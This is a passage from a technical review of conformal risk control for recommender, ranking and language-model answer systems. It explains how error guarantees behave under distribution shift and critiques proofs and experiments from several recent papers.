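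A single threshold for everyone affected users unequally. At strict targets, users who flagged fewer than one video in a thousand had a larger reduction in flagged videos than users who flagged more. The frequent flaggers supply most of the flags in the calibration data, so they largely determine the threshold, which is then stricter than the rare flaggers need. For example, if 60% of users flag one video in 2,000 and 40% flag one in 200, the second group accounts for almost nine flags in ten.

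The bound can also hold on average but fail for users who flag often, as it can for the insurer's flood questions. De Toni and colleagues suggest calibrating a separate threshold for each user with enough history. A user who flags rarely would then lose fewer new videos.

### Why safe replacements do not repair the proof

As the four-item example showed, the flagged share is not monotone when the system only removes items. De Toni and colleagues state in Proposition 3 that adding safe repeats makes it monotone. They omit the proof on the grounds that the repeats are never flagged.

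A pool of three videos is enough to test the proposition. The first is new and good, with a score of 1. The second is also new, with a score of 2, but the user would flag it. The third is a safe repeat, which stays in the pool at every threshold.

| Threshold | Videos in the pool | Flagged share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or lower | Good, flagged, safe | 1/3 |
| Above 1, up to 2 | Flagged, safe | 1/2 |
| Above 2 | Safe | 0 |

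Raising the threshold past 1 removes the good video, which raises the flagged share from a third to a half. The proposition is therefore false, even though the repeat is perfectly safe. Safe repeats don't add to the number of flagged videos, but removing a good video reduces the total that the system divides that number by.

Always filling all 20 slots would keep the total constant, which is enough if the system filters and ranks by the same score. The system then removes the lowest-ranked new video first. Only repeats rank below that video, so a repeat takes its slot and the number of flagged videos cannot rise.

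In the experiment, however, one model filtered the videos and another ranked them. When the models are separate, a flagged video can take the slot of a good one that the filter removed, as in the earlier example of a page with one slot. Safe repeats prevent this only when they rank above the remaining new videos. De Toni and colleagues write that their guarantee would still hold with a separate ranking model, but in such a case it does not.

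The measured results are still good evidence about KuaiRand. Individual lists can violate monotonicity without changing the average much. If the average flagged share falls steadily as the threshold rises, conformal risk control should come close to its target. That seems to have happened here with four quite different scoring models.

The reason for using conformal risk control was a guarantee that holds for any data and any ranking model, and the results do not restore it. On a platform with a worse filter, the flagged share might rise as the threshold tightened, and the theorem would not limit the increase. The records also contain flags only for videos that Kuaishou showed, so they cannot show how users would react to other recommendations.

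The platform could keep the replacements and calibrate with Learn then Test instead. This would bound the flagged share without relying on Proposition 3 or assuming that repeats are safe. A platform with millions of users could easily accept the wider safety margin.

### Leaving uncertain comparisons to people

A system can mark the uncertain parts of a ranking instead of shortening the list. *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues, 2026) studies this for decisions such as ranking job applicants. The model compares applicants two at a time, and when it abstains on a pair, a recruiter decides which applicant ranks higher.

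The company fixes the share of pairs that the model must answer, for example 80%. Ferrara and colleagues prove that the best policy is to answer the pairs with the lowest chance of error until that share is reached. This is Chow's rule with a limit on the recruiter's workload instead of a penalty for each abstention.

To estimate the chance of error, they convert the ranking scores into probabilities. In one of their two formulas, the probability that an applicant with score $a$ belongs above an applicant with score $b$ is

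$$\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a}+\theta e^{b}},$$

where θ is at least 1 and larger values make ties more likely. With scores of 2 and 1 and a θ of 1.5, the first applicant is better with probability 64%, the second with probability 20%, and the remaining 16% is the probability of a tie. If the model picks the first applicant, its estimated chance of error is 36%. The system makes this estimate for every calibration pair and sets the threshold so that 80% of the pairs fall below it.

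These steps use no labels, so the company can calibrate on pairs that nobody has judged, but the method cannot bound the error rate. A poor ranking model may answer exactly 80% of pairs and get many of them wrong.

The researchers tested the method on four collections of search queries, with target answer rates from 70% to 99%. The actual answer rate was within about 0.1 percentage points of the target on three collections and within about 0.2 on the smallest. Accuracy on the answered pairs rose as the model abstained more, but stayed flat when it abstained at random. The mix of outcomes among the answered pairs barely changed, so the model was not, for example, just avoiding ties.

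The results depended heavily on the choice of uncertainty measure. Entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the three outcomes, did worse than random abstention on all four collections with the formula above. Ferrara and colleagues attribute this to the formula's rather flat probabilities. Entropy can also put pairs in the wrong order. Probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have lower entropy than probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, so a system that uses entropy would answer the first pair, with a 50% chance of error, before the second, with a 40% chance.

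Abstaining on even a small share of pairs can leave a person with a lot of work. A list of 100 items contains 4,950 pairs, so abstaining on 5% of them leaves about 250 comparisons. The method also treats all pairs alike, although a doubtful comparison between the top two applicants matters more than one between the last two. Finally, it relies on the person deciding correctly, which Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge does not always happen.

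### A list length for each user

Recommendation systems usually show every user the same number of items. *Guaranteed Top-Adaptive-K in Recommendation* (Bisht, Gong and Xu) applies one score threshold to all users, so a user with many high-scoring items gets a longer list. The loss is 1 minus a measure of quality, such as the share of relevant items that the list contains. The algorithm starts with a high threshold and lowers it, which lengthens the lists, until the average loss on the calibration data falls below the target α.

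Their theorem states that with probability at least $1-\eta$, where η plays the part of δ, the true risk is at most

$$\alpha + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\eta)}{2n}},$$

for $m$ candidate thresholds, $n$ calibration users and a maximum loss of $B$. The bound covers all the candidates at once, so it does not need a monotone loss. But it allows the risk to exceed α. With 500 users, 100 thresholds, a maximum loss of 1 and η at 5%, the extra term is 0.091, so a target of 5% promises only 14%. To promise 5% itself, the company would have to subtract the extra term from its target, which takes more than 1,650 users even if the calibration loss is zero.

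Bisht and colleagues tested the method on films, music and office products, with five recommendation models, lists of at most 25 items and a target of 5%. The table shows the share of relevant items found with one of the models, DeepFM. The fixed lists have the average length that the new method produced on the calibration data. The best possible lengths are those set for each user with advance knowledge of which items are relevant.

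| Data | Fixed length | Length per user | Best possible lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 36% | 43% | 47% |
| Last.fm (music) | 33% | 43% | 47% |
| Amazon (office products) | 32% | 48% | 52% |

Choosing a length for each user clearly helped. The method also had better results and ran much faster than the one in *Top-Personalized-K Recommendation*, which estimates the value of every possible length for every user. On the Amazon data, it took 94 seconds on average, compared with over two hours for the older method.

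If lists contain 43% of the relevant items, the loss as the paper defines it is 57%, more than ten times the 5% target. Even the best possible list lengths leave a loss of 53%, so no threshold could have met the target with these models and a limit of 25 items. The guarantee therefore cannot have applied, because the theorem requires a calibration loss below α.

The 5% figure does roughly match the gap between the new method's results and the best possible ones. Across all models, datasets and quality measures, the new method was within 0.05 of the best possible result in 58 of 60 comparisons, and within 0.06 in the other two. Bisht and colleagues evaluate their results against the best possible result, so the 5% target may in practice have limited this gap. A bound on the gap would be a reasonable guarantee, but it differs from the one in the theorem.

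### What each promise would mean to a user

The table shows what a customer could expect if the insurer used each method for its help pages, with data like the calibration data.

| Method | What the customer could expect | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | On average, at most the chosen share of the results is bad | The list may be empty or lack the best page |
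| Xu and colleagues | On average, few relevant pages are missing, especially the most relevant ones | The list may be long, with many irrelevant pages and the best one at the bottom |
| De Toni and colleagues | Fewer unwanted results on a full page, probably close to the target | The proof does not cover the flagged share, and customers who complain often may see more than the average |
| Ferrara and colleagues | Staff have checked a fixed share of the comparisons behind the ranking | The remaining comparisons may be wrong at any rate |
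| Bisht and colleagues | A list length that suits the search | The list may miss most of the relevant pages |

The method of Xu and colleagues would best suit the claims investigator from the previous section, who would accept a long list with some irrelevant claims in it. A reader with little time would prefer the bound of Angelopoulos and colleagues, as long as the company also reports how often the list is empty.

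Neither bound quite fits the customer who needs just one useful page about rental cars, and none of the five methods limits how often a list contains no useful page. The insurer could set this bound with conformal risk control, because the loss is monotone. With 199 calibration searches and a target of 10%, it would lower the threshold until at most 19 of the searches showed no useful page. This works if every search has at least one useful page among its candidates. If some have none, even the longest list fails, and the insurer has to write the missing page or send those customers to its staff.

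## How a change in the data breaks the guarantee, and what each correction assumes

The guarantees described so far assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions. Suppose 90% of the insurer's questions are easy and 10% are hard. At the chosen threshold, the system sends a wrong reply to 2% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones. The overall error rate is

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%,$$

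which meets a 5% target. Then a storm brings in many complicated claims, and half the questions are now hard. The model, the threshold and the error rate on each kind of question are the same as before, but the overall error rate is

$$0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 11\%.$$

A larger calibration set from before the storm would not help, because it would only estimate the 3.8% more precisely.

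The first step in the proof of conformal risk control assumes that the new question is equally likely to be any of the 200 in the enlarged set. The proof fails after the storm because each hard question in that set is then nine times as likely as each easy one to be the new question.

### Four kinds of change

| What changes | Example for the insurer | Can the company see it without new labels? |
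|---|---|---|
| The mix of questions | A storm brings in more hard claims | Yes, by comparing old and new questions |
| Which answers are right | The company cuts its cover for rental cars abroad from 30 days to 14 | No, because customers ask the same questions |
| Both, a little at a time | Policies and customers' wording change from month to month | Only the change in the questions |
| The data, because of the system's own outputs | Customers learn that simple questions get instant replies, and send more of them | Only the change in the questions |

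Statisticians call the first kind *covariate shift*. The mix of questions changes, but the right answer to each question and the model's chance of finding it stay the same.

The second kind can raise the error rate without any visible sign. Suppose 5% of questions concern the length of cover abroad, and the system used to answer all of them correctly. After the cut, the answer "Yes, for up to 30 days" is wrong every time. The overall error rate rises from 3.8% to 8.8%, but the questions, drafts and confidence scores look the same as before.

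### Weighting the calibration questions

If the company knows how the mix has changed, it can correct for it. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced the correction for prediction sets in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Each calibration question gets a weight,

$$w(x) = \frac{\text{frequency of questions like } x \text{ now}}{\text{frequency of questions like } x \text{ in the calibration data}}.$$

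In the example, an easy question has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a hard one has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the method to any monotone loss. For a new question $x$, the company takes the least cautious threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,L_i(\lambda) + w(x)\,B}{\sum_i w(x_i) + w(x)} \le \alpha.$$

If every weight is 1, this is the original rule. The same proof works, because the probability that each of the 200 questions is the new one is proportional to its weight instead of 1 in 200.

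Suppose the 199 calibration questions include 179 easy and 20 hard ones. At a 5% target, the original rule allows nine wrong replies, whether the questions are easy or hard. With the weights, a wrong reply to a hard question counts as much as nine wrong replies to easy ones. The threshold also depends on the new question, since the imaginary worst case carries that question's weight. If one reply to a hard calibration question is wrong, the rule still allows eight wrong replies to easy ones when the new question is easy, but no others when it is hard. Conversely, Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the method becomes less cautious if easy cases become more common.

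Uneven weights make the result less reliable, because a few questions decide it. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this as a loss of sample size, which a common rule of thumb puts at

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

The insurer's 199 questions then count as about 72. Some bounds use only the largest weight, which can make them far too loose. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where a small set of cases has a weight of about 21 and all the others have about 0.99. A bound scaled by the largest weight treats the calibration set as about 21 times smaller, although the rule of thumb shrinks it by only about a sixth. Developers can cap large weights to steady the estimate, but the capped questions then count for too little, and the bound has to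 allow for that.

*KMM-CP* (2026) sets out the two assumptions behind weighting. The first is that the right answer to each question has not changed, so weighting cannot correct for the cut from 30 days to 14. The second is that every kind of new question also occurs in the old data. If the insurer starts selling pet insurance, no weighting of the calibration questions can make them represent questions about pets.

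Liu and colleagues calculate how large such a gap can be before certification becomes impossible. Suppose the system must answer at least a share β of new questions, with at most a share α of its answers wrong. If more than a share $1-(1-\alpha)\beta$ of new questions are of an unseen kind, the system has to answer so many of them that it would miss the error target if all those answers were wrong, and the data can't rule that out. With an error target of 10% and a required answer rate of 90%, the limit is 19%.

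In practice, the company has to estimate the weights. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell old questions from new ones, which requires no labels. With equal numbers of each, a classifier whose probabilities were exactly right would give a hard question a 5/6 probability of being new. The weight is the odds, 5/6 divided by 1/6, which is 5. But the theorem assumes the true weights, and the estimates can be wrong.

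Other methods use the same weights for other guarantees. Bai and Jin include them in their e-values, so that $E[L \cdot e] \le 1$ holds for the new mix and the rest of their argument still holds. Liu and colleagues also describe two papers from 2025. Zecchin and colleagues bound the average loss over all cases, and a theorem by Almeida and colleagues also covers the selective error rate, with a chosen failure probability. When the weights are estimates, that theorem assumes they are accurate.

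Weighting can even handle some changes that the system itself causes. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) deals with systems that learn from past results and so change which data they collect next. The observations then depend on one another, so the weights must account for the order in which they arrived. The developer must be able to quantify the shift, which is realistic if the system chooses the next experiment by a known rule, but much less so if customers change their habits in response to its replies.

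### Adding a penalty for distance

A different approach accepts any kind of change and adds its size to the bound. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, give each calibration question a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed before looking at the data. Questions that resemble the new one should get larger weights. With $N_w$ as the sum of the weights, the company takes the least cautious threshold that satisfies

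$$\frac{\sum_i w_i L_i(\lambda) + B}{N_w+1} \le \alpha.$$

For a loss between 0 and $B$, the expected loss on the new question is then at most

$$\alpha + B\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{N_w+1}\,d_i.$$

Here $d_i$ is the most that swapping the new question with calibration question $i$ can change the probability of any event, a measure called the total variation distance. If the data are exchangeable, every $d_i$ is zero and the penalty disappears.

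The bound holds whether the questions or their right answers change, but it can be too loose to use. After the storm, 40 in every 100 questions have changed from easy to hard, so each $d_i$ is 0.4. With equal weights and a 5% target, the bound is almost 45%, while the error rate in the example is 11%. Choosing different weights doesn't help, because every calibration question dates from before the storm and has the same $d_i$.

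The method works better when the drift is slow. Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.01 percentage points with each question. With equal weights on the insurer's 199 questions, the penalty is at most 2.0 points. If each question weighs 1% less than the one after it, the penalty falls to at most 1.4 points. But the weights add to only 86, which makes the calibration set effectively smaller. The rule therefore allows a weighted error rate of 3.9% instead of 4.5%.

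Farinhas and colleagues derive such weights by minimising the penalty while rewarding an even spread of weight. The best weights then fall exponentially with distance. Minimising the penalty alone would set every weight to zero, which ignores the data and leaves only the imaginary worst case. In other applications, the weights could depend on how similar each calibration question is to the new one, with a slightly different penalty.

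The bound holds whatever the distances $d_i$ are, but the company usually does not know them and so cannot calculate the bound. It could set an upper limit on $d_i$ if it had reason to believe that drift is slow, but that is an assumption about the future.

### A separate threshold for each group

The storm did harm because one threshold let easy questions make up for hard ones. The company can prevent this by calibrating a threshold for each group. If $R_g$ is the overall error rate in group $g$ and $q_g$ is the group's share of new questions, the error rate for any mix is

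$$\sum_g q_g R_g \le \alpha \sum_g q_g = \alpha,$$

provided that each $R_g$ is at most α. The company does not need to know the new shares or estimate any weights. The same argument works for the selective error rate, with each group's share of the answers in place of its share of the questions.

Each group needs its own calibration data, but the insurer has only 20 hard questions. Conformal risk control at a 5% target allows no wrong replies among them, since even with none the bound is (0 + 1)/21, or 4.8%. A guarantee with a 10% failure probability would require at least 45 hard questions without an error, so the system would have to withhold its answers to all hard questions until staff had labelled more.

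The protection also doesn't cover changes within a group. If the hard questions used to be about car accidents and are now about flooded basements, that group's threshold may be too low. Smaller groups would reduce this risk but leave fewer labels in each.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) arranges the groups in a tree to ease this problem. For the insurer, the tree might start with all questions, divide them into car and home insurance, and divide each of those by difficulty. Each group has its own threshold. The system first tries the most specific group that contains the question. If that group has no certified threshold, or the draft's score does not clear it, the system tries the next larger group. It abstains if the score clears none of the certified thresholds.

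The system therefore applies a larger group's threshold only to questions it left unanswered in the smaller groups, and these tend to be harder. A threshold calibrated on all car questions would be too lenient for them. Salem and colleagues calibrate from the most specific groups upward, removing the questions already answered in a smaller group. The version with the stronger guarantee uses a separate part of the calibration data for each level of the tree. Their default version reuses the same data at every level, which lets the system answer more questions but adds an error term to the guarantee.

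The Bonferroni correction covers all nodes at once by dividing the total failure probability among them. With five nodes and a total of 5%, each node gets 1%. At a 10% error target, a node then needs at least 44 answers without an error, compared with 29 for a single test at 5%.

Even the stronger version has a gap in its proof. At each node, the method tests 100 candidate thresholds and picks the most permissive one whose upper bound is below the target, but the proof treats that threshold as if it were the only one tested. Fixed-sequence testing, starting from a strict threshold, would close the gap.

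The larger groups also bring back part of the original problem. The leftover questions at the top of the tree include easy and hard questions about both cars and homes, so a storm can change that mix too. Only answers from the most specific groups are fully protected against a change in the mix.

### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

If the company soon learns whether each reply was right, it can adjust the threshold as it goes. Gibbs and Candès proposed this for prediction sets in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Kotte applies it to abstention, with the update

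$$\lambda_{t} = \lambda_{t-1} + \gamma\,(L_t S_t - \alpha),$$

where $L_t S_t$ is 1 if the system sent a wrong answer to question $t$ and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. (Kotte prints the opposite sign, which would loosen the threshold after an error.) With a 5% target and γ at 0.01, each wrong reply raises the threshold by 0.0095, and each right reply or abstention lowers it by 0.0005.

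Adding up the updates over $T$ questions gives

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t S_t = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\gamma T}.$$

The formula follows from arithmetic alone, so it holds for any sequence of questions, even one chosen by an adversary. Since the threshold stays roughly between 0 and 1, the overall error rate can differ from 5% by at most about 10 percentage points after 1,000 questions and 1 point after 10,000. The formula holds only if the threshold can rise above every score, so that the system can stop answering altogether.

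A system can meet its target error rate over a long period and still make many errors in a short one. Suppose the threshold starts at 0.80 and drifts down to 0.325 while the system makes no errors on 950 questions. Then the storm comes, and the system sends 50 wrong replies in a row, which bring the threshold back to 0.80. The error rate over the 1,000 questions is still exactly 5%. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) accordingly describes this long-run guarantee as weaker than the usual one. Larger adjustments to the threshold would end the run of errors sooner, but the threshold would also fluctuate more when the data is stable.

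Abstentions count as successes in this average, so the overall error rate settles near the target. The company could try to control the selective error rate instead by updating the threshold only after an answer. But if the threshold rose above every score, the system would stop answering and the threshold would never come down.

### Learning only from the answers given

Lee and colleagues address the selective error rate for systems that receive thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback only on the answers they give, not on the drafts they withhold. Their method, ExAUL, keeps a list of candidate thresholds and picks one at random for each question, favouring those that have performed well so far.

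One piece of feedback can be used to evaluate many thresholds. Suppose a draft scores 0.7 and the system sends it at a threshold of 0.5. It would have sent the same draft at any threshold up to 0.7, so the customer's verdict applies to all of them. If the threshold had been 0.8, the system would have withheld the draft, as it would at any threshold above 0.7. The results at thresholds up to 0.7 would then be unknown, because nobody would have judged the draft.

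The guarantee limits the number of excess errors, meaning wrong answers beyond the share α of the answers given. After $T$ questions and $N$ answers, that number is at most

$$\frac{N}{c} + \Bigl(1+\frac{1}{c}\Bigr)\cdot\text{regret}.$$

The constant $c$ sets how heavily the method penalises errors relative to abstentions. The regret is the method's total penalty minus that of the best single threshold in hindsight. Lee and colleagues set $c$ to $\sqrt{T}$ and prove that the regret also grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. With four times as many questions, the limit on excess errors roughly doubles, so the limit per question roughly halves. With 10,000 questions and 4,000 answers, the first term of the limit alone allows 40 excess errors.

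This correction assumes nothing about the data except that whoever chooses the questions and the right answers cannot see the current random threshold in advance. But the error rate among answers approaches the target only if the system keeps answering, because a few excess errors can be a large share of a small number of answers.

### Monitors that stay valid at every moment

A company that checks its error rate every week needs a bound that holds in all weeks at once, but the usual guarantees hold only at a single time fixed in advance. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves that when a threshold is recomputed as data arrive, its true risk can exceed the target infinitely often.

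Betting bounds solve the problem of repeated checking. They limit the chance of a false certificate over the whole sequence of bets, so the company can check after every question and stop at any time. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) runs a separate sequence of bets for each candidate threshold. Its example is a hospital that keeps retraining a small language model on its own cases. An automatic checker tests every answer for errors such as wrong dosages, and at most 5% of the released answers may fail.

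Each threshold has its own gambler, who bets only on outputs that the threshold would release. The system uses the most permissive threshold whose gambler has won enough. At a failure probability of 10%, a gambler needs about 247 pounds, instead of the 10 that would be enough for a single threshold with no restarts, because the failure probability has to cover all 15 thresholds and any later restarts. With a 5% target and a constant stake of one half, reaching 247 pounds takes 224 passes in a row, compared with 94 to reach 10 pounds.

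The gamblers' winnings are evidence that the threshold was safe at some point, but it may have become unsafe since. Khosravi and Huo therefore assume a limit on how much the risk can drift, and they restart the gamblers from time to time so that old winnings no longer count. They also assume that loosening the threshold never lowers the error rate. Under these conditions, with a chosen probability, the error rate among released answers stays at all times below the target plus an allowance for drift and a second allowance that shrinks as more answers are released.

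The method also requires a verdict on every output, including those the system withholds. If the hospital's checker is fast enough to run before release, the hospital could hold back every answer that fails. The monitor is useful when the verdict comes later, for example from a doctor who reviews the cases at the end of the day.

Kotte's monitor makes no assumption about drift. For each threshold, it keeps an upper bound on the average risk of all drafts so far that scored above that threshold, and the system uses the lowest threshold whose bound is within the target. With a chosen probability, these bounds hold at all times for any sequence of data. But because the average includes all past drafts, the bound reacts slowly to a change. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 drafts above a threshold were wrong and that the bound is 3.8%. If every later draft is wrong, the system will send more than 100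 of them before the bound passes 5%.

### Why no system can promise a low error rate at every moment

Some systems find out whether an answer was correct only if they give that answer. Kotte proves that such a system cannot guarantee, however the data change, that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the share of wrong answers among those it has given never exceeds α.

The system has to decide whether to answer before anyone knows whether the answer is right, so an adversary can wait for its first answer and make that one wrong. At that point, 100% of the system's answers are wrong. The system can therefore keep the guarantee only if its chance of ever answering is at most δ.

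Kotte concludes that the solution is full feedback, meaning outcomes for the withheld answers too. However, the argument doesn't depend on those outcomes being missing. Suppose the insurer's system withholds its first 1,000 drafts while staff check them all, and every draft that scores above 0.9 is right. The system then sends its first reply on the morning the policy changes, and that reply is wrong. Its error rate is 100%, so the same adversary also defeats a system with full feedback.

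Kotte's own monitor does not contradict this, because it bounds the average past risk of all drafts above a threshold, including those the system withheld. Full feedback does let a system learn whether a threshold is safe without risk to customers, whereas a system with partial feedback has to send answers at that threshold to find out.

Gibbs and Candès, like Lee and colleagues, avoid the impossibility by guaranteeing only a long-run average, while Khosravi and Huo avoid it by assuming the drift is limited. To protect against the first wrong reply after a sudden change, a company has to know about the change. An insurer usually knows when it rewrites a policy, and it can withhold replies about the affected clauses until it has new labels.

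### Why unknown weights prevent a joint guarantee

The second limit applies even if the right answers never change. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu and colleagues consider a company that has labelled old questions and unlabelled new ones, and wants to certify both the error target α and the required answer rate β on the new ones. All it knows about the weights is that none exceeds some bound, such as 2. They prove that when α and β are both one half, no amount of data is enough in general.

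To see why, take two narrow topics, scratches on rental cars in Spain and the same in Portugal. In the old data they are equally common. The model is wrong on 25% of questions about one and 75% about the other. In the new data, one topic is one and a half times as common as before and the other is half as common. If the topic with more errors has grown, the error rate for the pair is

$$\frac{1.5 \times 75\% + 0.5 \times 25\%}{2} = 62.5\%.$$

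If the other topic has grown, it is 37.5%.

Old labels show which topic in a pair has more errors, and new questions show which has grown. The company needs both kinds of data for the same pair to tell whether the topic with more errors has grown or shrunk. If there are so many pairs that hardly any has both a labelled old question and a new one, even a large amount of data will look almost the same whether the topics with more errors have grown in every pair or shrunk in every pair. Collecting more data does not remove this problem, because for any number of questions there is a finer set of topics that causes it again.

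In the proof, one threshold answers 56% of the new questions in both cases. With the error rates above, about 42% of its answers are wrong in the favourable case and 56% in the unfavourable case, where no threshold meets both requirements. A procedure that seldom issues false certificates must therefore usually refuse to certify a threshold in the unfavourable case. Since it can barely distinguish the two cases, it must also refuse at least half the time in some favourable cases.

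The required answer rate forces the system to answer questions on the doubtful topics. The construction also includes a block of safe questions, which make up a quarter of the total in both cases. A system that answered only those would meet the error target in either case but fall short of the required 50% answer rate.

Certification becomes possible again if the company knows the weights, or if it divides the questions into a fixed number of groups in advance and the weight is the same for all questions within a group. In the second case, the company has to estimate only one weight per group, which it can do by counting old and new questions. Liu and colleagues' procedure estimates these weights on one part of the data. On the rest, it tests the error rate and the answer rate much as Yu and Liu's procedure does. To test the error rate, it weights the labelled old questions and requires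 the upper bound on the average of $(L-\alpha)\cdot S$ to be far enough below zero to allow for errors in the weights. It measures the answer rate on unlabelled new questions.

A company that fails the first test may need more labelled old questions. If it fails the second, it may need more new questions, which cost less because nobody has to label them. Both tests need more data as the required answer rate gets closer to the highest possible rate. Halving the gap between the two rates takes about four times as many questions of each kind.

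The insurer could treat easy and hard questions as separate groups. Setting a threshold for each group would avoid estimating the weights, but each group would then have to meet the error target by itself. The weighted test lets low error on easy questions offset higher error on hard ones, as long as average error on the new mix stays within the target.

This certificate assumes that the weight is constant within each group. If the weight varies within a group, and the questions that become more common are also the ones the model tends to get wrong, the true error rate can exceed the certified one. The company can't detect this from the questions alone, so it would have to label some of the new ones.

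## Whether the guarantees held in tests under shift

Each correction in the previous section relies on an assumption that a company can seldom check, so it is important to test thresholds on data that have changed. Researchers have done this with harder mixes of questions, reworded prompts, gradual drift and new datasets.

A threshold can also appear to fail without any shift. Salem and colleagues measured how often this happens with ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 four-option school science questions. They randomly divided the questions into calibration and test halves 500 times. Each time, they chose the most permissive threshold whose binomial upper bound on the error rate among answered questions was at most 10%, with a failure probability of 5%. With Qwen3-4B, the system answered 85% of the test questions and got 7.0% of those answers wrong on average. But the measured error rate on the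 test half exceeded 10% in 11% of the divisions, and in about 9% with two other small models.

Random error in the test half is a more likely cause of the excess over 5% than a loose bound, which is Salem and colleagues' explanation. A loose bound would make violations rarer. A threshold that only just passes has a calibration error rate about 1.6 standard errors below the target. The test half is as large as the calibration half and has as much random error, so the test rate would exceed the target about 12% of the time even if the guarantee held exactly. A violation rate of around 10% is therefore normal for tests of this kind.

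### A harder mix of questions

Salem and colleagues then changed only the mix of easy, medium and hard questions. They sorted the questions into these thirds by the model's confidence and calibrated on equal shares of each. The test data was 50% hard, 33% medium and 17% easy. The target was again a selective error rate of 10%.

| Model | One threshold: error | One threshold: trials above target | Threshold per group: error | Threshold per group: trials above target |
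|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.9% | 47% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% | 32% | 3.2% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.1% | 15% | 4.7% | 11% |

With a single threshold, the safety margin offset the shift and kept the average error rate within the target for every model, though only barely for Qwen3-4B. But the guarantee for the particular threshold a company deploys did not hold. With Qwen3-4B, that threshold was too lenient almost half the time.

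Sorting by the model's own confidence could have biased this result, because the additional hard questions had low confidence scores by definition. The researchers therefore repeated the test using a different model's confidence to measure difficulty. The single threshold still missed the target in 31% to 39% of trials, while the separate thresholds missed it in 2% to 7%. This supports the argument that a threshold for each group protects against a change in the mix of easy and hard questions.

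The separate thresholds probably withheld many answers that the system could safely have given, since their error rate of about 3% is only a third of what the target allows. The comparison does not include answer rates. Without any shift, the researchers' full method, which adds a tree of groups, had no violations with Qwen3-4B in 500 trials but answered only 48% of questions, compared with 85% for the single threshold. They did not test the tree on the harder mix.

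### A reworded prompt

A company may rewrite its prompt far more often than its customers change their questions. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B on ARC Challenge with a default prompt and a target of 10%, then switched to a prompt in formal language or one that told the model to reason step by step.

| Prompt in use | Prompt used for calibration | Selective error rate | Answer rate |
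|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Default | 7.3% | 87% |
| Formal | Default | 7.8% | 90% |
| Reasoning | Default | 20.3% | 67% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning | 6.7% | 36% |

The formal prompt made almost no difference. With the reasoning prompt, the system answered fewer questions, but a fifth of the answers it gave were wrong, twice the target rate. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from about 6% to 14%.

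The researchers attribute the results to the reasoning prompt spreading the model's probability more evenly over the options. That would explain the lower answer rate, since fewer drafts would clear a fixed threshold, but not why errors rose among the drafts that still cleared it. For that to happen, a given score must have become a weaker sign of a right answer. Weighting the old questions could not have corrected this, because the questions had not changed.

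Recalibration corrected the error rate but cut the answer rate to 36%. An insurer that had switched to the reasoning prompt to get better replies would have been better off switching back. The test covers one model and one benchmark, so it can't show how common such failures are, but it does show that a change of wording can cause one. The insurer could at least have noticed the drop in the answer rate from 87% to 67% without any labels.

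### Gradual drift

Kotte simulated drift by keeping datasets in their stored order, calibrating on the first 60% and testing on the last 40%. The news articles in CoNLL, for example, are in order of publication. Fixed thresholds broke their target in 15 of 25 configurations, while thresholds adjusted after each outcome broke it in 1. In a second test, Kotte repeated high-loss examples up to three times. The share of violations rose from 8% to 56% with fixed thresholds and stayed below 12% with adjusted ones.

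These figures are weaker evidence than they look. They come from what Kotte calls the original run, and an earlier version of the code searched for thresholds without the stopping rule that makes fixed-sequence testing valid. Even without drift, the thresholds in the original run failed to meet a 10% target in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset where the system gave any answers. Drift therefore can't explain the whole 60%.

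The 4% figure has a different problem. The update printed in Kotte's paper has a reversed sign, so it loosens the threshold after an error. The pseudocode and the description in words contain the same reversal, so this is not a slip in one formula. With a 10% target and the paper's step size, each wrong answer lowers the threshold by 0.009, and each right answer or abstention raises it by 0.001. If the overall error rate is above 10%, the threshold falls, so the system answers more questions and makes more errors, which lowers the threshold further. If the rate is below 10%, the threshold rises until the system answers nothing.

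A system that never answers cannot exceed its error target, so the 4% could be the result of heavy abstention. Kotte does not report how often the systems answered in this test, or whether the violations were of the overall or the selective error rate. The original run may also have used a different rule. The 4% is therefore not a reason to trust adaptive thresholds until someone repeats the test.

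### Streams with feedback after every prompt

*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) provides better evidence, and its update does become more cautious after a failure. The system sets an upper limit on the risk of the model's next output. For a multiple-choice question, the risk is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. The actual risk should exceed the limit for 10% of prompts. If the limit is above 0.5, the system steps in, for example by abstaining. The guarantee therefore covers how often the limit is too low, not the share of answers that are wrong.

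They compared several ways of setting the limit. A fixed limit uses only the first stretch of data. An adjusted limit uses a window of recent prompts and changes after every outcome. PromptShift-CRC, their own method, also updates the limit after every outcome, but it gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one and uses recent prompts when none are similar.

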